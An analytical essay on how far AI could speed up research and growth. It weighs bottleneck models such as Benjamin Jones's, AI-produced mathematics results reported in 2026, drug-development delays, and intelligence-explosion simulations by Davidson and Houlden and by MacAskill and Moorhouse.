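Anthropic argues that major new ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This plausibly describes the past few years. But a company that automates this kind of work might use up the available improvements sooner, and then need a major new idea more often.

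The table shows what each measure would probably look like if a self-sustaining acceleration had begun, and what else could produce the same result.

| Measure | If an acceleration had begun | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of code | Near 100%, perhaps long before the acceleration | AI writes code of little value, or people still make the important decisions |
| Work without close supervision | A rising share that comes to include choosing research directions and judging results | Staff delegate more routine work, or create new work that is easy to delegate |
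| Productivity per researcher | Each capability point adds more than the last, beyond the threshold for acceleration | Staff overestimate their gains, or do more tasks of low value |
| Pace of AI progress | Repeated increases that growth in compute and staff can't explain | New training methods, or models tuned to the tests |

The pace at Anthropic has risen in a way that training compute doesn't explain, but a good tool would also produce one doubling. A one-off speed-up can't be distinguished from a self-sustaining acceleration until the pace rises again or stops rising. Anthropic's models are approaching the maximum score on many of its tests, so METR may need harder ones to detect a second rise.

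## How experiments limit what intelligence can speed up

The doubling that METR measured at Anthropic was in work that people and machines do almost entirely on computers. In medicine, a researcher who thinks twice as fast still has to wait for cells to grow and for patients to get better or worse. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, suggested treating intelligence as economists treat labour or land, as one input among several. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. Amodei asked which other inputs would run short if intelligence became plentiful, and so how large the marginal returns to intelligence would be.

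He listed five things that could hold progress back. The outside world moves at its own speed, so an experiment on mice takes months however clever the experimenter is. Data may be missing. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic, and even enormous computing power would let us predict them only slightly further ahead. People impose limits through laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials. Finally, physical laws impose limits, such as the speed of light.

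Physical laws are the only absolute limit on what intelligence can speed up. Amodei expects intelligence to eventually provide ways around many of the other limits, such as a test on cells that replaces one on live animals. The returns to intelligence could therefore be low at first and rise later.

### Amodei's estimate for biology

Amodei imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works at 10 to 100 times human speed, runs as millions of copies and directs laboratory work through robots or people. He guesses that it would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years, which is about 10 times faster.

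His argument depends on a small number of discoveries, mostly new ways to measure or alter living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. Biologists make perhaps one a year, and he thinks these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. He believes smarter researchers could make them at least ten times as often, because a few people make most of them, often on small budgets, and because many could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

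The CRISPR case is suggestive, though hindsight makes it look easier than it was. A researcher in the 1980s would have had to pick CRISPR out from many other bacterial oddities that led nowhere. The same few people might also keep succeeding partly because they have the best laboratories.

The estimate also depends on the rest of biology speeding up as much as the major discoveries do. If those discoveries account for half of progress and become ten times as frequent while the other half stays at its old pace, the field speeds up only 5.5 times, and 50 to 100 years of progress take 9 to 18 years. Amodei gets a factor of ten because he thinks nearly everything else in biology follows from these discoveries.

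He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year. Both require a speed-up of at least 100 times, but the delay before any results arrive matters more over a single year. Suppose a new treatment takes three years of experiments that have to follow one another. A thousand teams working in parallel would finish nothing in the first year, but within ten years each could complete three treatments, with every treatment building on the last.

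Clinical trials seem to be the hardest delay to shorten. Amodei argues that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. The number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect, so a drug with four times the effect needs about a sixteenth as many. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and he thinks two would have been enough. But smaller trials are not always shorter. Testing a drug against ageing might take decades even if it worked very well, unless researchers found an early sign in the body that reliably predicted the outcome.

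Amodei expects AI to help build better AI, but he thinks this will matter less than people imagine, because factors other than intelligence will limit what the better systems can achieve. He accepts step 4 of the original inference but thinks step 5 holds only within limits.

### A model of research as a set of tasks

Benjamin Jones (2025) built a model to address Amodei's question in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. (Charles Jones, whose growth equation appeared earlier, is a different economist.) In the model, research consists of many tasks, some done by people and some by machines, and a laboratory divides a fixed budget among them. The effect of AI depends on the share of tasks it does, how well it does them, and how much slow tasks hold back the rest.

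A number called θ (theta) represents the strength of the bottlenecks. If *r* is the output of each task, then

pace of progress ∝ (average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

The value of θ determines what kind of average this is. Suppose two equally important tasks each have an output of 1, and AI raises one of them to a million. With θ at 1, it is the ordinary average, and the pace rises to about 500,000. With θ at 0, it is the geometric average, and the pace rises to 1,000. With θ at −1, it is the harmonic average, and the pace rises only to about 2, because nearly all the remaining difficulty is in the task that did not improve.

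Jones mostly uses a θ of −1 and assumes that a third of research spending goes on machines and other non-labour inputs. If those machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. Removing a third of the difficulty would make research 1.5 times as fast, and spending the money saved on the remaining tasks would multiply its speed by another 1.5.

Much of the non-labour spending goes on microscopes, buildings and chemicals, which AI can't replace. If AI covers only half of the existing machine tasks, even infinitely good AI makes progress only 1.44 times as fast.

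Progress can speed up much more if AI also takes over work from people. If people keep a share ρ (rho) of their present tasks, and machines become infinitely good at everything else, the maximum speed-up is

1 / (ρ × 2/3)²

When AI automates 25% of human research tasks, ρ is 0.75 and the maximum is 4. When it automates 90%, ρ is 0.1 and the maximum is 225. The table also shows results for machines that are better than today's but not perfect. It uses the same assumption as Jones's examples, that machines already do half of all research tasks.

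| What AI does | As good as today's machines | 10 times better | 100 times better | Infinitely good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of existing machine tasks | 1 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.44 |
| All existing machine tasks | 1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| Those and 25% of human tasks | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| Those and 90% of human tasks | 2.0 | 14 | 59 | 225 |
| Everything | 2.25 | 22.5 | 225 | No limit |

In the second row, going from ten times better to infinitely better adds less than the first tenfold improvement. A system that is ten times better than today's machines and does 90% of human tasks beats an infinitely good one that does 25%. So a forecast for any field has to start with how much of the work AI can do.

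AI would have to take over at least 53% of human research tasks to make progress ten times as fast, the speedup Amodei expects in biology. The share rises to about 60% if machines are 100 times better than today's, and to about 80% if they are ten times better. Amodei could accept these numbers, since the AI he describes does or directs nearly everything biologists do. He and Jones differ mainly over how many tasks people will still have to do.

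Nobody has measured that share for biology. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) separates tasks that people can do remotely from those that need a physical presence, and counts surgery as physical however much thought it takes. It cites an estimate that 60% of workers could work from home at the height of the pandemic. If 60% of research tasks could also be done remotely, infinitely good AI without robots could speed up progress at most 14-fold. If only 40% could, as seems more likely in a laboratory science, the limit would be about sixfold.

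### How strong the bottlenecks are

All of these limits are very sensitive to θ. If machines became perfect at their existing tasks, progress would be at most 1.8 times as fast with θ at −2, 3.4 times with θ at −0.5 and about 86 times with θ at −0.1. (A θ of −1 is the same as a σ of 0.5 in the earlier discussion of whether researchers can replace compute.)

One reason to expect a θ near −1 comes from computing. Amdahl's law gives the speed of a system whose parts work one after another. If a fraction *p* of the running time becomes *k* times faster, the whole becomes

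1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

times faster. With *p* at one third and *k* unlimited, this is 1.5. The ten-week project in the opening discussion followed the same rule, which is a harmonic average of the speeds of the parts. It holds exactly only if the parts run in sequence and nobody can move resources from the fast ones to the slow ones. Researchers can often do both kinds of rearranging, so the law is a useful analogy for research but can't establish the value of θ.

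Jones's statistical evidence comes from his earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention* (2019). They estimated how a team's results depend on its members' individual records in each of hundreds of fields of science and technology. θ appeared to be below zero in every field and was about −1 in the typical one. At that value, a pair with individual scores of 1 and 9 would be expected to produce work at a level of about 1.8, rather than their average of 5.

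The study is good evidence that weak team members hold back strong ones, but weaker evidence about machines. Jones partly acknowledges this by noting that the study varied people and not machines. A slow experiment only delays a paper, whereas a co-author who makes mistakes can spoil it. Strong scientists may also save their best ideas for their strongest collaborators, which would make mixed teams look worse than they are.

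Jones also appeals to history. His computer can invert a large matrix in a minute, which would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding of the economy doesn't advance thousands of times faster than it used to. AlphaFold, an AI system, can also predict in moments the shapes of proteins, which used to be very difficult, but it hasn't sped up drug design very much. These examples count against a θ close to 1. But research was getting harder over the same decades, and we don't know how much progress in economics would have slowed without computers.

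Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, divide research into four stages: generating questions, generating ideas, designing something to test and testing it. They multiply the productivity of the stages together, so a tenfold improvement in design makes the whole process ten times as productive, even if testing stays the same. They stress that a weak stage can hold back the others, but their formula puts no ceiling on the benefit from improving a single stage, whereas Jones's harmonic average does. Kording and Marinescu's model also has a ceiling, but they take their measure of how well intelligence can replace physical inputs from data on labour and capital in factories.

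Measuring θ in the fields that matter would be better than assuming a value. Jones suggests breaking a research project into tasks, varying the effort on each at random and recording how the results change. Until somebody does this, a θ of −1 is a reasonable guess, but a θ of −0.1 would have very different implications.

### Budgets, staff and experiments that disappear

Jones's laboratory has a fixed budget but can hire as many people as it can afford at the going wage. That is realistic for one laboratory, but a whole field can't quickly find 50% more trained immunologists. If nobody could hire, the money saved on machines couldn't be put to good use, and the limit of 2.25 would fall to 1.5, the limit of 4 to about 2.7, and the limit of 225 to 150.

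Governments might also spend much more on research if AI made each dollar of it more productive, since research takes up only about 3% of the economy. In the model, doubling the budget doubles the pace, at least at first, so tripling it would turn a 2.25-fold speed-up into an almost sevenfold one. In practice, the gain would be smaller because the extra spending would push up wages and equipment prices.

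The model's fixed list of tasks may be a more serious weakness. If a new cell test made animal studies unnecessary, removing them from the project would have the same effect as a machine that did them instantly at no cost. If AI made half of the human tasks unnecessary in this way, and machines did their own tasks perfectly, the maximum speed-up would be a factor of nine. Amodei expects intelligence to get around bottlenecks by making tasks unnecessary, but the model can represent this only if we count removed tasks as automated.

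New tools can also add tasks for people. Bronwyn Hall, an economist who wrote a commentary on Jones's model, points out that computers transformed important parts of particle physics, but people still do a large share of the work. Somebody has to build and calibrate each new instrument and interpret its output. Since past research tools have added tasks as well as removed them, it would be surprising if AI only removed them.

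AI could also get more out of experiments without replacing them or making them faster. Suppose one in ten drugs that enter trials works. If AI helped researchers choose candidates so well that five in ten worked, the same number of trials would produce five times as many working drugs. This seems possible in principle, but it requires predicting what a drug will do in a whole patient, which is much harder than predicting how it will behave in a test tube.

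### Results in mathematics

Jones expects the largest speed-ups in fields such as pure mathematics, where nearly all the work is thinking, and much smaller ones in drug development and particle physics. Mathematicians now have a few months of evidence about the prediction for their field.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. It is one of the Millennium problems, a short list of famous unsolved questions in mathematics. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that the company wrote the entire result in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs.

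On 6 October, OpenAI published a batch of results on open math problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026, *On mass-produced math*) counted 722 papers on 372 problems, out of about 4,000 that OpenAI had given its model. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Most of the results came from one prompt to one AI agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). The average result took about as much compute as three hours of ChatGPT Pro (OpenAI, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*).

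Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that this compute cost $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, each of the 372 problems cost between about $1,000 and $11,000. A mathematician might spend years on one of them.

One paper in the batch concerned the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Under the Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, all the zeros that matter lie on the line where the real part equals 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Earlier proofs had excluded only a thin, narrowing sliver of the region where these zeros could lie.

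This record lasted about six weeks. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Ignoring smaller factors, the October result limits the error in the standard estimate of the number of primes below 10^24 to about 10^21, and the November result limits it to about 10^12.

Alpöge's proof is a Lean library of 17 million lines, which Williams thinks is probably more Lean code than people have ever written (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, 2026). Volunteers still checked it within about a day. They confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the Riemann Hypothesis and ran the proof through several independent checkers (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). One checker accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes (Sutherland,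 *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

These 28 minutes largely explain why AI has moved so fast here. A cancer drug trial can take years to show whether an idea was right, while a mathematician with a formal proof can find out the same afternoon. An AI system can also use the proof checker thousands of times while it is still looking for the proof.

Results can also build on one another quickly. Alpöge's timeline, described by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, runs from a result OpenAI announced on 6 October to a more general version of the hypothesis on 16 November. OpenAI's model was also using its own discoveries before any outside mathematician had read them. Four other papers in OpenAI's batch cite the batch's zeta function result, and the paper on whether any algorithm can tell which equations have solutions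 in fractions relies on two more of the batch's new results.

Alpöge says he guided the work to the right setting, but that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end and suggested the step he found most astonishing. Agrawal and colleagues assumed in March that human judgement would remain hard for AI to match for about ten years, especially where data are sparse. That assumption already looks doubtful, at least in mathematics.

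### How much faster mathematics is moving

A week before Alpöge's announcement, the forecast on the site Metaculus for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still around 2035, and in July it had been in the 2040s. But we can learn little about the average speed-up from one early solution, because people talk about the problems that AI solved and not the ones it failed to solve.

OpenAI's batch is a better sample because we know roughly how many problems the model attempted. It made progress on about 9% of the 4,000. To calculate a speed-up factor, we would also need to know how many of those problems mathematicians would have solved in an ordinary year. The batch represents about nine years of work if the answer is 40, but less than two if it is 200. Nobody has published such a figure, and the problems also differ greatly in importance.

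A batch like this could also be a one-off. When a new model first becomes able to solve a certain kind of problem, it can work through all the examples that have accumulated over decades. After that, the pace depends on how fast mathematicians pose new problems and how fast the models improve. In September and October, the models were clearly improving fast enough to keep the results coming, but two or three months are not enough to tell whether that pace will last.

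Mathematicians also want to understand why a result is true, and AI has made less progress on this. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of his proof and gave up after more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument massively, but until they do, people can use the theorem without learning much from the proof.

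Proofs without a Lean version take longer to check. Only 42% of the 372 results came with a complete one, so people had to read the other 200 or more. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. Even with a Lean proof, someone has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question. That check was easy for the Riemann hypothesis because experts had already agreed on the formal statement.

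Mathematicians now obtain correct theorems much faster than they used to, probably with a larger speedup than in any other field, but the pace at which they understand those theorems has risen much less. Which pace matters more for future progress depends on whether AI systems can keep choosing good problems and building on their own proofs without waiting for people to understand them.

### Proteins and patients

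Agrawal and colleagues think AI has so far been most useful to science at the design stage, and they consider AlphaFold a strong aid there. Researchers still have to find out whether the designs work.

Suppose an AI system designs proteins to bind to a chosen target, as many drugs do, and one design in nine succeeds. If nobody can predict which designs will bind, researchers have to make and test about nine proteins for each one that does.

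A better model would mostly save materials at this stage, because laboratories can test many proteins side by side. If every design worked, a laboratory would need to make one protein instead of nine, but nine may take hardly any longer than one. A better model would save far more time at stages where researchers have to wait for one result before they can choose the next experiment.

Binding is also only an early step. To develop a cancer drug, Jones explains, researchers must identify a mutation, work out what the affected protein does, find a compound that blocks it strongly enough without serious side effects, and then test that compound in cells, animals and people. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said that AI might cut the time needed to design a drug from ten years to months or even weeks. If a drug took four years to design and six to test in patients, designing it instantly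 would still leave six years of testing, so the first such drug would arrive only 1.7 times as fast.

More drugs could follow close behind it, however. If AI produced ten times as many good candidates, and hospitals could run ten times as many trials, after those six years ten times as many drugs would reach patients each year. The number of trials would depend on money, doctors and volunteers. AI can't supply volunteers, although trials of drugs with larger effects would need fewer of them.

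The contrast with mathematics is partly due to timing. A drug designed with AI this year would probably take years to reach the market even if everything went well. The lack of AI-designed cures today is therefore weak evidence about how much AI will eventually speed up medicine, but good evidence that the speed-up won't arrive as suddenly as it did in number theory.

### Time saved and hypotheses waiting

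Jones notes that researchers already use AI to review literature, write code and edit papers. Much of that work doesn't have to wait for an experiment.

Suppose AI saves a scientist seven hours in a 45-hour week. The scientist could then do about 18% more work, though the gain in research would be smaller if some of the saved hours went to teaching, administration or shorter workdays.

Extra hypotheses might then have to wait for testing. Agrawal and colleagues warn that experiments and clinical trials may keep overall productivity from rising much for a long time, even though AI has already changed other parts of scientific discovery.

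Research can speed up even as the backlog of untested hypotheses grows. Suppose a laboratory used to come up with 12 hypotheses a year and test 10, and with AI it comes up with 24 and tests 15. Its backlog now grows by nine a year instead of two, although it tests 50% more than before. The laboratory also benefits from having more hypotheses to choose from if AI is good at judging which are promising, but the extra hypotheses help little if they are mainly plausible ideas that nobody can rank.

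## How far and how fast technology could advance

Slow experiments matter more when the predicted speed-up is larger. A century of progress in a decade is a speed-up of 10 times. Three centuries of progress in three days is a speed-up of about 36,500 times, which leaves far less time for steps that nobody can hurry.

| Forecast | Speed-up factor | Time for each year of progress at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
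| Three years in one year | 3 | 4 months |
| A century in a decade | 10 | 5 weeks |
| A century in a year | 100 | 3.7 days |
| Three centuries in three days | 36,500 | 14 minutes |

Steps that don't depend on one another can happen at the same time, so the speed of progress is limited by the longest chain in which each step needs the result of the one before. For 300 years of progress to fit into three days, the steps in that chain that nobody can speed up must take no more than 72 hours in total. A single three-month training run in the chain limits the speedup to a factor of 1,200, and a single six-year drug trial limits it to 50. Even mathematics might be too slow. One program took 28 minutes to check the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge released in November 2026. One such check for each of the 300 years would take almost six days if each result had to wait for the last.

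A much better mind might be able to skip most of the intermediate steps that people took. Engineers built computers from vacuum tubes before they had chips, but a designer who understood physics well enough might go straight to the final design. Somebody would still have to manufacture the result, starting with today's machines, and three days is not long enough to build a factory. A few fields could therefore conceivably gain three centuries of ideas in three days, but turning those ideas into working technology would take longer.

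Forecasts measured in days have mostly been about AI itself. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) contrast their results with the views of Yudkowsky, who expected an intelligence explosion lasting "months or years, or days or seconds", and Bostrom, who found it plausible that AI could go from human level to superintelligence in days or weeks. Neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom was estimating how long it would then take to rebuild physical infrastructure such as hospitals and power stations.

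### Faster thought, more copies and better thought

Faster thought helps most with long chains of reasoning, such as a proof in which every line depends on the one above, while more copies help with work that divides into separate parts, such as searching through a thousand candidate materials. One researcher who thinks 30 times as fast can finish a 30-step argument in the time one step normally takes, but 30 copies working at normal speed can't. The fast researcher can also do the separate parts one after another, so an increase in speed is usually more useful than the same increase in the number of researchers.

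Davidson and Houlden estimate that, with compute for experiments fixed, 30 times as many researchers would make AI software progress about 2.8 times as fast, while researchers who think 30 times as fast would make it 5.5 times as fast. Both figures are far below 30 because thought is only one of the inputs to research. Adding researchers helps less than speeding up their thinking because extra researchers duplicate one another's work.

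Adding researchers or having them think faster does not make an experiment run faster. Better thinking can make some experiments unnecessary, and better researchers may find a step that any number of weaker ones would miss. The value of better thinking is harder to measure than that of speed or numbers, and a forecast that counts only workers and their speed leaves it out.

Progress would probably bring a mixture of more copies, faster thinking and greater ability. Davidson and Houlden cite Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of what a company might gain from a million-fold increase in effective compute, which is compute multiplied by software efficiency. The company could run 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and considerably more able. A workforce of 30,000 expert-level systems thinking at 30 times human speed would become 30 million superhuman ones thinking at 120 times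 human speed. In three days, each would have about a year to think. To produce three centuries of progress in that time, their numbers and ability would have to speed up progress another 300-fold, even if experiments took no time.

### A simulation of AI progress

Davidson and Houlden's simulation begins when AI can replace each researcher at an AI company with 30 equally able systems that think 30 times as fast. Compute stays fixed from then on, and the feedback loop runs until the software nears a ceiling. They ran the simulation many times, drawing the uncertain inputs from wide ranges. These are the three that matter most:

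| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial jump in the pace of software progress | 2-fold | 8-fold | 32-fold |
| Returns to research effort (*r*) when the simulation begins | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of AI progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The range for the initial jump rests partly on a survey of five AI researchers. When asked directly, the researchers guessed that such a workforce would make overall AI progress 2 to 20 times as fast. Most of the other methods Davidson and Houlden tried gave a jump in software progress by a factor of 10 to 28. They chose a lower median because weaker AI systems would already have made the easiest improvements.

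The minimum compute needed to train a system of a given ability limits how far training efficiency can improve. A person's lifetime of learning takes very roughly 10^24 calculations, and Davidson and Houlden suppose that the first fully automated research system will take 10^28. Matching human learning would therefore be a 10,000-fold efficiency gain, and they widen this estimate to a range of 100-fold to a million-fold.

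Davidson and Houlden then estimate how much better than human learning the best possible learning could be. At one data point per second, a person takes in about a billion in 30 years, which is very little for a brain with about 10^14 connections. The rule that developers use to balance a language model's size against its data implies that a better-trained system could match the brain with 10,000 to 100,000 times less compute. Better teaching material might add more, as might algorithms that neurons can't run. Davidson and Houlden put the further gain at between 10^4 and 10^10, which brings the total to between 10^6 and 10^16.

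They call this a massive remaining uncertainty, which seems right, since the estimate multiplies a series of guesses and applies a rule for language models to a brain. Researchers have measured a 700-fold gain for GPT-2, which is less than a thousandth of the estimate's low end.

At least three years of AI progress fit into one year in about 60% of the simulations, and at least ten years did in about 20%. Davidson and Houlden conclude that AI progress could easily be more than 3 times as fast over a year and might be more than 10 times as fast, but won't be 30 times as fast without a major new paradigm. Effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year, so 30 years of progress at that rate would require a 10^30-fold gain, far above their ceiling.

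These results depend much more on the initial jump than on the feedback loop. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so with compute fixed, software must improve six times as fast to deliver three years of AI progress in one. If the pace stayed where the initial jump put it, their range for that jump would give a 60% chance of three years of progress in one and a 17% chance of ten. Those are almost exactly the simulation's results. The runs in which progress sped up seem to have roughly offset the runs in which it faded.

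The feedback loop matters more for short bursts. In 12% of the simulations, ten years of progress took four months, which is 30 times the recent pace. No initial jump in the assumed range could produce that pace by itself.

A new model also takes time to train. When Davidson and Houlden let companies use some of their software gains to shorten training, the results hardly changed. Chan and colleagues are less sure how much training could be shortened, and note that training runs can now take three months or more. If runs stayed that long, a company could train at most four generations a year in sequence, and each would have to bring two and a half years of progress to make progress ten times faster. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that once research is fast enough, the length of the development cycle limits how quickly progress can build on itself. Companies can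 also improve a model after its main training, which is much quicker, but nobody knows how much they could gain that way.

### The case for a century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse extend the argument from AI to technology as a whole. They start with the growth of research effort. In early 2025, the cost of running an AI model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the hardware available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends would let the number of AIs doing research grow 25-fold a year, compared with growth of about 4% a year in human research effort.

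MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI research effort as growing 600 times faster than human research effort, based on annual growth rates of 2,400% and 4%. Comparing doubling times instead gives a ratio of about 80, since AI effort would double every 11 weeks and human effort every 18 years. The difference is enormous by either measure, but it matters little while AI does a tiny part of the world's research. That stage could be short. If AI effort were 1% of human effort and grew 25-fold a year, it would overtake human effort in less than a year and a half.

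From then on, total research effort would grow at roughly the rate of AI effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that rate to fall. In their conservative scenario, training runs have stopped growing, there is no self-sustaining software loop, and AI effort grows only fivefold a year. That still makes it ten million times as large after a decade.

They estimate that a century of progress in a decade would take about a 600-fold increase in research effort over that decade. The estimate uses an equation like Charles Jones's, in which ideas get harder to find and researchers duplicate one another's work. The conservative scenario far exceeds this increase and would bring more than 300 years of progress.

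That result holds even if researchers duplicate much of one another's work. Suppose 4% annual growth in effort is just enough to keep progress steady. In the conservative scenario, Jones's equation then gives about 315 years of progress if there is no duplication (λ = 1) and about 220 years if λ is 0.5.

The allowance for experiments and equipment is the weaker step. To account for them, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required increase in effort from roughly 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, which the conservative scenario still exceeds by a factor of a thousand. A tenfold allowance makes sense if extra thought can always make up for scarce experiments, though less efficiently. But in Benjamin Jones's model of research, slow tasks limit overall progress, so a ten-million-fold increase in thought might achieve hardly more than a thousandfold one. Progress then depends on how many of the tasks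 AI and robots can do, which we can't infer from the growth rate of AI effort.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing one experiment and analysing its results, reuse old data, and replace some experiments with simulations. They add that people could build more laboratories, which robots could eventually run. These are good reasons to expect more from each experiment, but they don't show how much more.

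They also argue that overall progress depends on the average field, not the slowest. There could be a century of progress even if medicine and particle physics stood still, as long as mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields moved fast enough. That is true of an average, but it makes "a century of progress" a much less useful description, because even a thousand years of progress in number theory would not make up for a lack of new medicines.

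MacAskill and Moorhouse think it more likely than not that a century's worth of technological progress will happen in a decade. Chan and colleagues are more cautious. They say that even AI that surpasses people in general ability might not speed up technology much, because experiments, regulation and building supply chains for specialised materials take time. A tenfold speedup seems quite possible if AI and robots can take over most research tasks, but the growth figures alone don't show that it is likely.

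By the same equation, fitting three centuries of progress into three days would require research effort to jump about 400-million-fold at once, even if every experiment were instant and no work were duplicated. The world has around ten million researchers, so that would be equivalent to four million billion people. If each ran on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses, they would need almost half as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Fewer would be needed if they were better thinkers, but they would have to be vastly better.

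### Feedback through the whole economy

Faster research can also make the economy grow, and a larger economy can pay for more research. In the model by Davidson and colleagues, progress in one sector helps the others. Better software helps engineers design chips, better chips run more AI workers, and those workers produce goods as well as ideas. Part of the extra output then pays for more chips.

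Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that for growth to accelerate, each dollar the economy spends on running AI must eventually return more than a dollar of output. A return of $1.10 leaves more to reinvest in every round, but if the return is 90 cents, the effect fades.

Whether this condition holds depends on labour's share of income, how steeply returns to research diminish, and the share of tasks that AI does in each sector. Using historical estimates of the first two, they find that AI would need to automate only 13% of tasks in every sector for growth to become explosive. Automating 8% would double the growth rate without an explosion. A task in chip research counts for about ten times as much as a task in producing ordinary goods, because chip research has had much better returns than other research.

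The earlier scenario, in which a singularity occurs within six years, combines full automation of software research with 5% automation elsewhere. That 5% is well short of the threshold, but fully automating software research makes up the difference. Growth would then keep accelerating until something outside the model stopped it.

The six-year figure leaves out bottlenecks. The model multiplies the contributions of different tasks, so enough AI work on a few tasks can make up for a shortage of everything else. Davidson and colleagues think bottlenecks are important, though they find that fast enough automation can overcome them. They also warn that an economy just past the threshold might take many decades to explode. The scenario shows that modest automation could matter a great deal, but it is not a forecast for six years from now.

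### Weak links

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) assumes, by contrast, that every task is essential and that an abundance of one can't make up for a lack of another. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) illustrates Charles Jones's idea with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which was lost in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, no matter how well the other parts worked. It also quotes his observation that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, although nobody has become 100 million times as productive.

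In their model, suppose machines become infinitely good at tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy. Total output then rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily one task can replace another. Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so perfecting it would raise output by about 1%. Perfecting all the thinking that people do at a computer, which they put at a third of the economy, would add about 18%. With σ at 0.5 it would add 50%, and with σ at 0.75 it would more than triple output.

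Estimates of how much AI would raise output depend heavily on the formula used to combine the contributions of different tasks. Suppose AI made tasks that account for 13% of the economy a million times more productive. Output would rise sixfold if the contributions are multiplied together, as in the six-year scenario, but only 6% if the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3.

The 18% figure also assumes that people whose work is taken over by machines produce nothing else. If they moved to the remaining jobs and were just as good at them, the gain would be closer to 80%. Many of them would not be as good at nursing or wiring houses, however, and even the larger gain would be a one-off rise in the level of output.

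Growth can accelerate as machines take over more tasks. Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and reaches 9.6% by 2040. In the second simulation, income becomes infinite around 2060 unless people always have to do some of the essential tasks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that faster growth comes only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

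The historical figures behind these simulations are less reliable than they appear. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated in each period, and they call this a "heroic measurement". In their main estimate, machines in the private sector improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers did. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the gap was only 0.1 points a year.

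The model may also underestimate how much research could speed up. It uses the same mix of output to produce ideas as to produce everything else, so tasks such as running a kindergarten hold back research as much as the economy. But a shortage of kindergarten teachers wouldn't much delay the design of a new chip. Technology could advance several times faster while national income, which includes a lot of care and construction work, grew only a little faster than before.

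Critics mostly dispute how soon machines will do the remaining work. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones does. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) argues that economists who predict slow growth are really predicting that full automation won't happen. This seems right, since Jones and Tonetti also get explosive growth once machines can do everything, and Davidson and colleagues also get slow growth if machines keep running into tasks they can't do.

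### Adoption and the productivity figures

Machines that can do a job raise output only once people use them for it. The AI critics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect adoption to take decades in much of the economy, because organisations, laws and habits change slowly however fast the technology improves. They point to electricity, which did little for factory productivity for about 40 years, until owners redesigned their buildings and jobs around electric motors.

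Businesses can start using software much faster than they could rebuild factories, and new companies can design their work around AI from the start. Slow adoption also does little to delay the feedback loop inside an AI company, which can use a better model in its own research almost immediately. Slow adoption is a stronger argument against rapid change in hospitals, construction and government. It also means that a speed-up in research would take time to show up in national statistics.

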